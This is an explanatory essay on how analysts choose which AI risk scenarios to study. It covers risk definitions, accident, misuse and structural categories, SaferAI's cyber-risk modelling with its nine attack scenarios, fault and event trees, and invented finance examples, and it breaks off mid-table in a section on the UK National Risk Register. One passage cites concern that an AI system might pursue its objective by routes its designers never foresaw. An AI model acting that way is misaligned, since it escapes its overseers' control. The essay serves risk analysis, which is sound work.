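# How analysts choose which AI risk scenarios to study

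## What an AI risk scenario is, and why analysts have to choose

An AI risk scenario is an account of how an artificial intelligence system could contribute to a particular harm. It traces the events that lead from a source of danger to the harm, and specifies the domain, the period and the people or organisations whose actions drive those events. Governments, AI companies and researchers write scenarios to decide what to test a model for, which safeguards to build and which rules to pass. There are far more possible scenarios than anyone can work through, so analysts have to pick a few, and a danger that nobody picks may go unexamined until it does damage.

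### Hazards, harms and three questions

Much of the vocabulary of AI risk comes from earlier arguments over the safety of nuclear reactors. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, distinguished a hazard, which is a source of danger, from a risk, which also includes how likely that source is to do damage. The ocean is always a hazard, but crossing it in a liner carries much less risk than crossing it in a rowboat, because the liner is a safeguard. They wrote this as risk equals hazard divided by safeguards, which means that adding safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. They also counted awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is safer than one who does not. With AI, the hazard may be a fault in a system or something a model can do, such as writing working malicious code. The harm is the resulting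 damage to people, property or institutions.

A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each line of the answer is a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of them:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

Here *s* describes a scenario, *p* is its probability and *x* measures its damage. If the scenario is vague, it is hard to know what *p* and *x* refer to. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 272 experts how probable various levels of harm were for 24 broad kinds of AI risk, and acknowledged that experts rating the same risk may have had different causal pathways in mind.

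With voice cloning, for example, the hazard is a model that can imitate a person's voice from a short recording, and the harm is a company losing money. An analyst has to supply the events that connect them: a fraud group gets the model, collects recordings of a finance director, and uses the imitated voice to phone a junior accountant, who makes the transfer. If the analyst also specifies that the company is a mid-sized European manufacturer and the year is 2027, someone could test the scenario, put a probability on it, or show it to be wrong.

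A threat model, like a scenario, describes who or what could cause a given harm, by what route and with which capabilities, but it can leave out the date and the order of events. In the fraud example, the threat model describes a small criminal group that works by telephone and has a cloned voice and some knowledge of how the firm approves payments.

Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common shorthand of risk as probability times consequence. The product can give a rare, catastrophic scenario the same score as a frequent, minor one, and they thought the two were clearly different. They also acknowledged that any list of scenarios is limited, because each entry is a category. In a reactor, for example, "pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a well-known analysis of nuclear accidents, had gone further and argued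 that the true list is infinite, that any analysis is finite, and that the scenarios to worry about are those the analysts never thought of.

Kaplan and Garrick agreed that no list of reactor accident scenarios can be complete, but not that reactors should therefore stay unbuilt, because any alternative has an infinite list of its own. They proposed adding a category called "other" and asking how probable it is. They noted that there is always some evidence for this estimate, since nothing in that category has happened yet, or it would already be on the list. This evidence is less reassuring for AI than for reactors, because the abilities of AI systems change from year to year, and a year without such an event is mostly evidence about that year's systems.

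### Accident, misuse and structure

People who write about AI risk usually start from categories rather than a list of scenarios. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) sets out the three most common categories. It found that the field already divided risks into two of these, misuse and accident. Misuse risk is the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm, as with faked video for political disruption or a drone that finds its own target and explodes. Accident risk is harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways. The paper's typical example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and hits something.

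They objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved, when the chain of causes is often much longer. So they added a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes people's incentives and surroundings, and how those incentives affect decisions about the technology.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate the idea with the European railway system before the First World War. According to one prominent account of the war's origins, interlocking timetables meant that a state had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start and widen a war that many scholars attribute largely to defensive decisions and uncertainty. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so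 the example explains the idea but doesn't prove that such effects are common.

They give a parallel AI example from nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state might fear losing that ability and feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve any AI system. They leave open how plausible this is.

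Incentives can also cause what looks like a technical failure. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed someone, and commentators at first blamed a brittle vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that system off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

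### Why the categories overlap

The Uber crash is an accident by the definition above, but it also has structural causes. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone take this as a reason to treat structure as a way of looking at risks rather than a separate category of risk. In another of their examples, researchers may release language models because publication helps their reputation, and someone else may then use the models to mass-produce misinformation, which is misuse with a structural cause. They also note that firms may hand more and more control to AI systems because that is the only way to stay competitive, which need not involve malice or incompetence. Since almost any risk has some structural side, they argue, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. Analysts can still ask how much changing incentives would reduce a given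 risk.

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger attacked the older two-way split more sharply. He thinks most existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable loss, is structural in the way climate change is. He expects reckless or negligent deployment by people who will accept some danger to everyone in return for a large gain to themselves. In his view, calling the result an accident makes it sound unforeseeable and excuses the developers, while calling it misuse suggests that someone intended it. He later added that he objects to the dichotomy more than to the words.

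Several readers thought Krueger had misread the word "accident". John Wentworth replied that in engineering it usually means a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated". Rohin Shah pointed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while blaming Boeing, and said that "structural" is the word that suggests no one was at fault. Krueger granted that this was a good point, but worried that "accident" would lead people to conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and to overlook the incentives that keep pushing them to be less so. Steven Byrnes defended the split as practical, because newcomers tend to assume that talk of AI killing everyone means somebody told it to, and people need a word for the case where those who switched it on didn't want that.

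The critics have good examples of how people use the word "accident", though another reader noted that road-safety specialists are moving away from it for roughly Krueger's reason. His other point holds either way. Sorting harm into intended and unintended leaves no good place for harm that a developer foresaw, did not want and risked anyway. A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post observed that the law has several steps between intent and accident: a known side effect, recklessness about a known chance, and negligence about a chance one should have known. An analyst who wants to tell these apart has to write into the scenario what the developer knew.

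Adding categories has not removed the overlap, since the Uber crash would still fit under two headings in either of two four-way divisions published in 2025. Google DeepMind's division has misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, so a system pursuing the wrong goal no longer shares a heading with one that simply errs. The division from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI shares only the misuse heading with Google DeepMind's. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) summarises its categories as misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risks.

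Kaplan and Garrick wanted their categories of scenario to be mutually exclusive, so that no event would appear in more than one. The usual AI categories overlap, and even the 24 finer ones in Saeri and colleagues' survey do. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Adding up the probabilities of such categories would count some events twice.

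### What the categories are still good for

The categories remain useful for the narrower task of identifying whose behaviour would have to change. An analyst who treats a harm as misuse looks at a malicious person's motives and access to the technology, and may recommend that researchers review dangerous work before publishing it. One who treats it as an accident looks at the competence and caution of engineers, and at making systems easier to interpret and less likely to fail in new circumstances. The structural perspective is for cases where changing any one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare these cases to an avalanche, where asking why the slope was so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off. The relevant actors are then legislatures, agencies and courts, though between countries there is no higher authority to fill that role.

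An analyst who takes the accident view of the Uber crash looks at the engineers who disabled the brake. One who takes the structural view looks at the executives whose plans put the engineers under pressure, and at the safety and liability rules that the company's competitors would also have to follow. Both views are useful, and an analyst does not need to decide whether the crash was really an accident or a structural problem.

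The choice of category also affects whom an analyst consults. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that people concerned with misuse turned to experts in other technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, such as biotechnology, while people concerned with accidents turned to machine-learning engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to consult historians and social scientists as well, because many of them study how unintended bad outcomes come about.

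### How many risks there are to choose from

The best-known count comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database in which researchers collect risks from published frameworks and sort them. Its first edition, in August 2024, had about 770 entries from 43 frameworks. The latest exact figure is in Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*: 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. (The project's own *About Us* page gives the rounder and older figure of more than 1,600.)

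The count is of entries, and one danger can appear many times under different names because the researchers record each risk as its source presented it. They complain that the field uses different words for identical concerns. They sort the entries into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The April 2025 edition, which accompanies the preprint Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), *The AI Risk Repository*, also measured how many subdomains each source covered. The average framework covered 8 of the 24, and the broadest covered 19. An analyst who starts from a single published list will therefore miss some subdomains.

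The same edition is relevant to the dispute over accident and misuse. Slattery and colleagues coded 34% of the risks as intentional and 35% as unintentional. For the remaining 31%, the source had not made the intention clear, so a reader could not sort them into accident and misuse without adding facts. Each entry is also still a category, from which an analyst can build many scenarios by combining actors, targets and vectors (the types of attack or other routes by which harm reaches a target).

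### Choosing what to study, what to mitigate and what to regulate

Selection has at least three different purposes, and a scenario can be a good choice for one and a poor choice for another.

Because the aim of research is knowledge, the best scenarios to study are those that analysts understand poorly and that would change important decisions if they turned out to be realistic. The nuclear deterrence scenario qualifies, even for someone who thinks it improbable, because analysts don't yet know how plausible it is. Fraud with faked voices or video may be a weaker candidate for basic research, since analysts already understand much of how it works.

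The order can reverse for mitigation. Saeri and colleagues describe deepfake fraud as one of the harms already hurting people daily, so an effective safeguard would start reducing harm at once. They cite two standard sources on how to set priorities. Under the risk framework of NIST, the American standards institute, organisations triage risks because their resources are finite. Under ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, organisations should rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and divide effort in proportion to expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Kaplan and Garrick rejected that product as a definition of risk, but it is easier to defend as a rule for dividing a budget.

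Saeri and colleagues asked separately who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it, because you can't tell from a risk's severity who should act. They break responsibility into who can address the risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. A company with a safety budget especially needs to know which risks it can address, because it may be able to do almost nothing about a very severe risk but could halve a smaller one by next month.

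Regulation requires still more. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that collective rules need a sufficiently common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring those lines, and political means of punishing those who cross them. A rule that test cars must drive with emergency braking switched on would be fairly easy to write and check, but a rule against making another state's submarines easier to find would not, however serious the danger.

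These purposes are easy to confuse because each produces a list of important risks. But a company's ranking for dividing its safety budget would be a poor research agenda, because it would put well-understood problems with known remedies near the top and might omit the scenarios that most need research.

Five approaches to the choice are in use or on offer:

1. Analysts can rank scenarios by likelihood and severity and work down from the top.
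2. They can start from harms that have already occurred and ask which of these could recur or grow.
3. They can run each risk through a screening test, a list of pass-or-fail criteria, and give a full assessment only to the risks that meet it.
4. They can set aside places for structural scenarios, which are easy to overlook when no single person or failure is to blame.
5. They can choose scenarios as a set, so that together they cover several different futures.

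## From a category to a scenario: fixing the domain, the period and the actors

Each of the five approaches needs a set of scenarios to choose from, and a category such as misuse does not provide one. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, say a scenario should include the chain of events from hazard to harm, the conditions that must already hold, and the points at which a safeguard might work or fail. Safeguards are easy to forget, and when a scenario leaves them out, almost any hazard seems to lead straight to disaster.

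Nearly all of those researchers work at SaferAI, a research organisation that has also published a procedure for narrowing a whole domain to a short list of scenarios. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide it into six steps, two that produce the scenarios and four that attach numbers to them. They have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks, though they believe it would also suit weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI systems and harmful manipulation. They make no such claim for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption.

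### Listing actors, targets and vectors

The analyst begins with a domain and a unit of harm. SaferAI's researchers chose cyberattacks by people who use AI, looked about twelve months ahead, and counted harm in US dollars per year. Cyberattacks also cause psychological and physical harm, and one on critical infrastructure could kill people. But a single unit lets an analyst compare very different attacks. The unit also affects which attacks look important. Measured in dollars, an attack that shuts down an ambulance dispatch centre for an afternoon might look minor even if several people died as a result.

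Next the analyst lists who might attack, whom they might attack and how. Murray and colleagues recommend taking each list from an established taxonomy, so that other analysts can repeat the exercise. They classify actors on a scale of "operational capacity" from the research organisation RAND, which runs from OC1, amateur attempts by hobbyist hackers, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They take targets from official American and British lists of critical infrastructure sectors, such as healthcare and transport. Their list of attack vectors starts from work by Rodriguez and colleagues, whose study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks covers seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service.

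Combining the lists gives 560 possibilities. The paper doesn't show the multiplication, but five levels of actor and seven types of attack would imply 16 kinds of target (5 × 16 × 7 = 560).

The team changed its lists when it put them to use. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) name only 13 sectors, which they sort into four groups with similar weaknesses and enemies. This grouping alone would reduce the count to 140. They also rewrote the list of attacks, because phishing is only one step in an attack and does not specify what the attacker does once inside. They considered adding lists of attackers' intentions and targets' defences, but decided that an analyst could infer the intention from the actor and vector, and the defences from the target.

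### Pruning the combinations

The methodology paper has five rules for shortening the list, two of which remove combinations. An analyst applying the historical data rule keeps combinations that have been common in the past, with a few novel elements for variety. An analyst applying the plausibility rule drops combinations that make little sense, such as hobbyists attacking a well-guarded defence contractor.

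The other three rules concern uplift, which is what AI adds to an attacker's chance, speed or scale of success. One keeps scenarios that depend on the AI capabilities likely to affect the risk most. The throughput rule favours scenarios in which AI lets attackers do much more of something they already do, even if each attempt is no better than before. The novelty rule selects attacks that were previously impossible. Murray and colleagues suggest that faster and more widespread AI attacks might overwhelm defences that used to be sufficient, which could mean more attacks on electrical grids or the banking system.

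The cyber paper uses slightly different rules. Murray and colleagues kept prevalence and realism, dropped the separate rule for novelty, merged the AI questions into a single test of whether AI would give noticeable uplift, and added a rule against near-duplicates. They worked through several versions of the list with four cybersecurity experts and ended with nine scenarios.

| Scenario | Actor | Target | Vector |
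|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | OC1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Deceptive messages, including fake business emails |
| Data breach | OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Bought login details, then theft and extortion |
| Selling access to other criminals | OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Phishing, then software that steals login details |
| Denial of service | OC3 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Flooding a service with traffic from many machines |
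| Ransomware, small firm | OC3 | Small enterprise with money or valuable data | Flaw in a public-facing application, then double extortion |
| Ransomware, large firm | OC3 | Large enterprise with money or valuable data | Flaw in a public-facing application, then double extortion |
| Sabotage, small facility | OC4 | Critical infrastructure | Moving from office computers to industrial controls |
| Sabotage, large facility | OC4 | Critical infrastructure | Moving from office computers to industrial controls |
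| Espionage | OC5 | Targets of interest to states | Malware that keeps changing its form, then data theft |

(In double extortion, the attackers encrypt a victim's files and also steal copies.)

Six of the nine scenarios have targets in the same group, and none has a target in the group that includes transport and emergency services. The researchers say they wanted good coverage of common and damaging attacks, and the imbalance may be reasonable for that purpose, but someone who runs an ambulance service would learn little from the list.

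The pairs test whether AI helps attackers move up to bigger victims, which an analyst couldn't do after merging the two scenarios in a pair as near-duplicates. The ransomware estimates gave little sign of such a move, since AI increased the number of groups attacking small firms but barely changed the number attacking large ones.

Choosing scenarios by expected uplift also limits how far the results generalize. In the models, the best AI of October 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Because the researchers had picked these nine partly for their expected uplift, this isn't evidence that AI makes most kinds of cyberattack worse.

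Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the preference for history also has a drawback. Experts told them to expect wholly new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI-driven worm, but the paper's rules would probably exclude such a scenario. Murray and colleagues think the bias may be justified over twelve months, because novel attacks are probably a small part of the risk in that time.

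### The risk equation

For each surviving scenario, the analyst estimates four quantities and multiplies them:

$$\text{Annual risk} = N \times A \times P \times D$$

*N* is the number of actors who attempt this kind of attack, *A* is the number of attempts each makes per year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *D* is the damage from a success. In an invented example, 20 groups each try 50 times a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $1 million of damage with each success. Their expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI let each group try 100 times a year and succeed 3% of the time, expected damage would rise to $60 million a year. The extra $40 million is the marginal risk, the part that AI adds.

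The equation separates effects that a vaguer scenario would combine. AI might draw new people into crime or let existing criminals work faster, and a defender would respond differently to each. Murray and colleagues split the frequency of attacks into *N* and *A* for this reason. For harms with no attacker, they give a more general version with three terms: how often a chain of events starts, how likely it is to run to its end, and how much harm results.

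The analyst first estimates all this assuming attackers have no useful AI, mainly from past attacks and incident reports, and has an expert check the figures. In one case the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is reassuring about that reviewer and those estimates, but the test covered only one person.

Analysts can take a baseline from the past only if similar attacks have already happened. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. If no such hackers attempt this today, *N* and *A* are both zero, and multiplying them by any factor still gives zero. An analyst would have to justify absolute numbers from scratch. This is a practical reason for the pruning rules to favour familiar attacks, whether or not those attacks are the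 ones to worry about.

The probability of success needs the most work, because an attack has many steps. The cyber paper takes its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that divides what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network, moving through it and removing data. The analyst picks the tactics that a particular attack can't do without. Experts then estimate the chance of succeeding at each one, given success at the one before:

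$$P = \prod_{i} P(s_i \mid s_{i-1})$$

Here $s_i$ means success at step *i*. Some steps can happen in more than one way, and the analyst has to specify how the options combine. Suppose an attacker has two independent ways into a network, each with a 30% chance of working. If the attack needs both, the chance of getting in is 9%. If either is enough and the attacker can try both, it is 51%. If trying one rules out the other, perhaps because a failed attempt would alert the defenders, it is 30%.

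### How finely to split a scenario

Dividing an attack into narrower steps is useful up to a point. An expert can estimate a narrow step without weighing several considerations at once, and the finished model shows where the attack is most likely to fail, which helps a defender decide where to spend money. Narrow steps are also easier to match with benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do.

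Past some point, though, more steps make the estimate worse. Murray and colleagues give the example of asking whether a state's hackers would succeed in getting into a network. An expert can answer from a general sense of how often such attempts succeed. If the analyst instead asks about each specific way in, the model will leave out some that hackers use and that the expert's overall answer would have covered. Experts estimating different parts may also imagine different methods, so multiplying their answers can produce a probability for an attack that none of them had in mind.

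Small errors multiply as well. If experts put each of ten steps 10% too low, the final probability comes out at about a third of what it should be. (Every added step also makes the story itself less probable, which is a separate matter from estimating it badly.)

Something similar happened in the cyber paper. Its estimates implied that espionage by the most capable states would do less damage with the AI of October 2025 than with no AI. Part of the stated reasoning was that clumsy tools might get in the way of skilled hackers. Murray and colleagues explain that slight reductions in several factors combined into a large one. They also found that the estimators had often replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which pulled the average down further. The estimators were language models playing cybersecurity experts, so the result is weak evidence about espionage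 and better evidence of how a multi-step risk model can magnify modest quirks in its inputs.

Language models did the estimating because human experts are slow and expensive. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts for a Delphi study, a survey in which experts give estimates, discuss them and then revise them. Nine accepted, and they had time for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against a small firm. Each expert had to judge its ten factors at five levels of AI capability, which made 50 estimates per round.

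SaferAI's rule of thumb is to stop splitting an attack into steps once an expert could reasonably estimate each step and the steps capture the different ways AI might help. The analyst leaves out steps that are useful to the attacker but not necessary, and steps that would fail for a reason already counted elsewhere. A step should stay whole when there are data on how often attackers complete it but not on how they do so. In the cyber paper, "getting in" therefore remained a single step for states, whose methods are often secret.

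Keeping steps whole also has a drawback. An attacker may have to move from machine to machine several times during one attack, and the experts had to give a single probability that covered all the moves and allowed for later ones being easier. Murray and colleagues list this as a weakness of their method and suggest breaking such questions down further in future. So the right number of steps isn't settled, even for the domain where they have worked hardest.

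### Building forwards and backwards

An analyst can construct the chain of events from either end. Engineers have standard diagrams for both, which Touzet and colleagues adapt to AI.

An event tree starts with something going wrong and works forwards. In one example, a company releases, without sufficient safeguards, a model that can devise highly convincing phishing schemes. The analyst then asks whether criminals adapt the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether an attack compromises critical infrastructure. Each yes or no opens a different branch, and the branches end in outcomes that range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure.

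To build a fault tree, the analyst starts with an unwanted outcome, such as a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election, and works backwards to its possible causes. AND gates connect causes that must all occur, and OR gates connect causes where any one is enough. The finished tree shows the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that would produce the harm. A safeguard that blocks a failure found in every minimal cut set prevents the harm, provided the tree is complete.

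Forward construction suits those who know the hazard but not where it might lead, such as a developer with a new model, while backward construction suits those who know which outcome they fear, such as a hospital or an election authority. A bow-tie diagram combines the two approaches, with a critical event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Analysts can also put a small fault tree inside an event tree to work out how likely each safeguard is to fail.

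With both kinds of tree, the analyst assumes that the branches can be drawn in advance. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, doubt that this assumption is safe for advanced AI. A pump in a power station fails in a limited number of ways, whereas an AI system might find a route to its objective that its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the problem to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Trees are still useful for the routes people can think of, but an AI analyst has less reason than a reactor engineer to believe that the trees include every important route.

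### Other places to start

SaferAI's lists begin with an attacker, so they are hard to apply to harms that nobody intends. Wisakanto and colleagues begin with the AI system. The assessor goes through the system's capabilities, specialised knowledge and affordances (what its setting allows it to do, for instance through access to tools) and asks what hazards each could create, alone or in combination. The assessor then traces paths forward from these features to harms in society, and back from harms to features. Where precise probabilities would be guesswork, the method uses wide probability bands, each perhaps ten times the one below.

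They argue that current assessments concentrate on a few commonly cited dangers and rest on undocumented assumptions about which ones matter. Starting from the system is a reasonable remedy, since an assessor may find a hazard that nobody has listed. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but "potentially overwhelming", which is hard to dispute because a general-purpose model has so many capabilities.

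Analysts can narrow the choice by looking for bottlenecks. According to Murray and colleagues, Rodriguez and colleagues defined a bottleneck as any step that takes at least 10% of the resources an attack requires, then measured how much AI reduces the resources needed for those steps. If a step already takes few resources, reducing them further has little effect on who can attack, so an analyst can set many AI capabilities aside. This method works best where there are enough past attacks to show what resources each step takes.

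A different method starts from the shape of a risk. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes risks along seven dimensions:

- intent: whether anyone means to cause the harm
- competency: whether the AI succeeds at something unwanted or fails at something wanted
- entity: whether humans, AI systems or both together bring it about
- polarity: whether one agent is involved or many interacting ones
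- linearity: whether causes follow one another in a line or feed back on themselves
- reach: whether the harm stays with those involved or spills over to others
- order: whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of some earlier effect

These dimensions allow 192 combinations, and Chin examines six risks. Chin included three of them (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and a sudden loss of control) because AI companies already test for the related capabilities. Chin added gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict because they have different combinations of features. Selecting only from what companies test would have left out all risks that involve many interacting agents or work through feedback.

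The dimensions are most useful for producing variants. An analyst with a scenario about one AI agent can change the polarity and ask what would happen with a hundred. But the labels depend on judgement, as Chin acknowledges, and the paper applies them inconsistently. It first describes gradual loss of control as "variable" in both competency and order, then as "competent" and "first-order" in the summary. The dimensions also do not include a date or a particular victim, so an analyst has to add both.

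The 2025 framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI builds scenarios from a shorter list of elements, namely the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that makes the harm possible. This is close to SaferAI's list of actors and vectors, with two differences. Accidents fit more easily, because a faulty system can be a source of threat without anyone intending an attack. The deployment environment is also a separate element, which matters because two models with identical capabilities can pose different risks if one only drafts reports for a bank and the other can move the bank's money.

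### Three scenarios for finance in 2027

Finance makes a good worked example because all three of the usual categories produce a scenario in the same market. In this example, the domain is trading in the shares of large companies on one country's exchange, the period is 2027, and the unit of harm is dollars lost by investors. The firms and figures are invented, and the examples show how to construct a scenario and are not predictions.

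The accident begins at a medium-sized asset manager whose AI agent places orders without a person approving each one. A supplier's data feed gives prices in pounds when the agent is set up to read pence, so every share appears to have lost 99% of its value and the agent starts to sell. An event tree works forwards from this error through three safeguards. The firm's limit on order size might stop the sale, a trader might notice and switch the agent off, or the exchange might halt trading in the affected shares. If these safeguards fail 10%, 30% and 50% of the time, given that the earlier ones have failed, then 1.5% of such feed errors end in a large loss. With four errors a year, the firm should expect such a loss about once in 17 years. The scenario has no attacker, so the three-term version of the risk equation applies.

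For misuse, the actor is a criminal group of five people. They bet on a fall in a manufacturer's share price, publish a fabricated report and video of a fatal explosion at its main factory, and take their profit before the company can deny it. All four terms of the equation apply here. The analyst must estimate how many such groups exist and how often each would try. The group succeeds only if it places its bet without attracting attention, the story spreads, the price falls and it gets its money out. Damage is what other investors lose by selling at the false price. People spread false rumours to move share prices long before AI, so the analyst has a baseline for measuring uplift. An analyst might prune a version in which a lone amateur crashes the government bond market, much as SaferAI removed the scenario of hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure.

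The structural scenario is easier to build backwards. The unwanted outcome is a 10% fall in the whole market within an hour, without any event that would justify it. For this to happen, many firms must sell at once, AND buyers must withdraw, AND trading halts must fail to restore calm. The firms might sell at once because they use the same supplier's model and it misreads a signal, OR because their separate models learned from similar data and reach the same conclusion. That gives two minimal cut sets. Better trading halts would block both, while breaking up a dominant supplier would block only the first.

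The danger in this scenario comes from the connection between the firms, and none of them needs to have made an error of its own. Suppose that each of ten firms has a 1% chance of wrongly selling everything on a particular day. If the firms are independent, the chance that all ten do so is one in a hundred billion billion. If they all depend on one model and the fault is in the model, the chance is close to 1%. An analyst who assessed each firm separately and multiplied the probabilities would miss nearly all of the risk. Murray and colleagues represent a shared cause as a common "parent" of the steps that depend on it, although they kept their own cyber models simple and left out many such links.

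The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is a partial precedent. Leading American share indices fell abruptly and recovered within half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. Chin recounts that investigators traced the fall to a single large order to sell futures contracts, followed by further selling by high-frequency trading algorithms. Chin also points out that the collapse took minutes but the move to automated trading had taken years, so there was no single moment at which anyone could object. The episode is good evidence that automated traders can drive one another's selling, but an analyst would have to establish separately that firms in 2027 would depend on the same AI models, for example by finding out who supplies those models.

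One of the three scenarios can also lead to another. The group's fabricated explosion could be the signal that sets off the general sale, perhaps without its members expecting it. SaferAI had a similar difficulty with criminals who break into networks and sell the access, because most of the damage occurs later, when someone else uses it. Murray and colleagues suggest chaining models together, so that the end of one scenario becomes the start of another. The analyst must then count the losses from the general sale in only one of the totals.

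### Moving the date to 2030

Changing the year means going back through the actors, capabilities and defences, because they won't all change at the same speed. An analyst might make these assumptions about 2030:

| Scenario | Actors | Capabilities | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's agent errs | The agent also manages the firm's borrowing and currency trades | It works for weeks between reviews | Firms rehearse shutdowns, but fewer traders could take over by hand |
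| Fabricated news | One person with an AI agent does the work of five | The false report arrives with matching documents, witnesses and expert comment | Companies sign their announcements digitally, so that trading systems can check them |
| Firms sell together | Pension funds and small brokers have joined the larger firms | Models react to one another across several markets | Supervisors know which firms share a supplier, and exchanges coordinate their halts |

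Each entry is a separate guess that needs its own evidence, and not all the scenarios become more dangerous over time. Digital signatures could make the fabricated explosion much harder to pull off in 2030 than in 2027, even though the forgery is better. The accident might become rarer but more expensive. Labelling a scenario only "AI market manipulation", with no year, would hide these differences.

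SaferAI's method helps least with the defences column. Murray and colleagues did not model how defenders would respond to AI because they thought attackers were likely to adopt it faster. That is easier to accept for the next twelve months than for several years. They also warn that crime changes quickly. The ransomware group Cl0p, for example, used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal them, but now increasingly just steals them. Such changes also weaken the case for favouring historically common attacks, a rule SaferAI defended only for scenarios covering a short period.

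An analyst can avoid some of the guessing by fixing a level of capability instead of a year. The cyber paper estimates risk for the best AI of October 2025, which could complete 55% of the tasks on one hacking benchmark and 12.5% on another, and for a system that could complete all the tasks on both. It gives no date for the second system, so readers who expect fast progress and readers who expect slow progress can use the same estimate and disagree only about when it applies. For the finance example, the analyst would write "once an agent can manage a fund for a month without supervision" instead of "in 2030". The actors and defences would still need a date, because digital signatures and rules about shared suppliers don't arrive automatically when the models improve.

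## Ranking scenarios by likelihood and severity

The standard advice in risk management, and probably most people's first idea, is to rank scenarios by likelihood and severity and start with the worst. For AI, both are hard to estimate, and even good estimates aren't enough to decide which scenario to study.

### The case for expected harm

Suppose one scenario has a 2% chance of killing 100,000 people and another has a 50% chance of killing 1,000. Multiplying probability by deaths gives an expected harm of 2,000 deaths for the first and 500 for the second. An analyst who can work on only one, and knows nothing else about them, should pick the first, even though it will probably never happen. An analyst who skipped this calculation could easily pick the second because it feels more real.

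Ranking also makes hidden judgements explicit. A team that assigns six people to deepfakes and nobody to attacks on the power grid has made a judgement about what matters, even if nobody wrote it down. If the team publishes its estimates, a critic can say which number is wrong and by how much.

The case is strongest for harms that nobody could reverse or learn from. After a plane crash, investigators look for the cause, and what they find makes later flights safer. After human extinction there would be no investigators. Trial and error corrects most bad estimates of risk, but it can't correct that one. An analyst can allow for this by adding a weight:

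$$\text{Priority} = p \times x \times w$$

Here *p* is the probability of the scenario, *x* is the damage, and *w* is a weight equal to 1 for harms that people could recover from and higher for permanent ones. If *x* already includes everything that later generations would lose, a large *w* counts the same loss twice, so *w* should then cover only the lost chance to learn. Used carefully, the weight partly addresses Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying probability by damage.

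### How the British government ranks emergencies

The British government ranks national emergencies in roughly this way. Its *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, is the public version of an internal security assessment. It has 95 entries, from floods and heatwaves to attacks on satellites.

According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which is the worst plausible version, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, they assume that up to half the population develops symptoms. Panels from industry, charities, universities and local bodies challenge the assessments, and each scenario gets a score on two scales.

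| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
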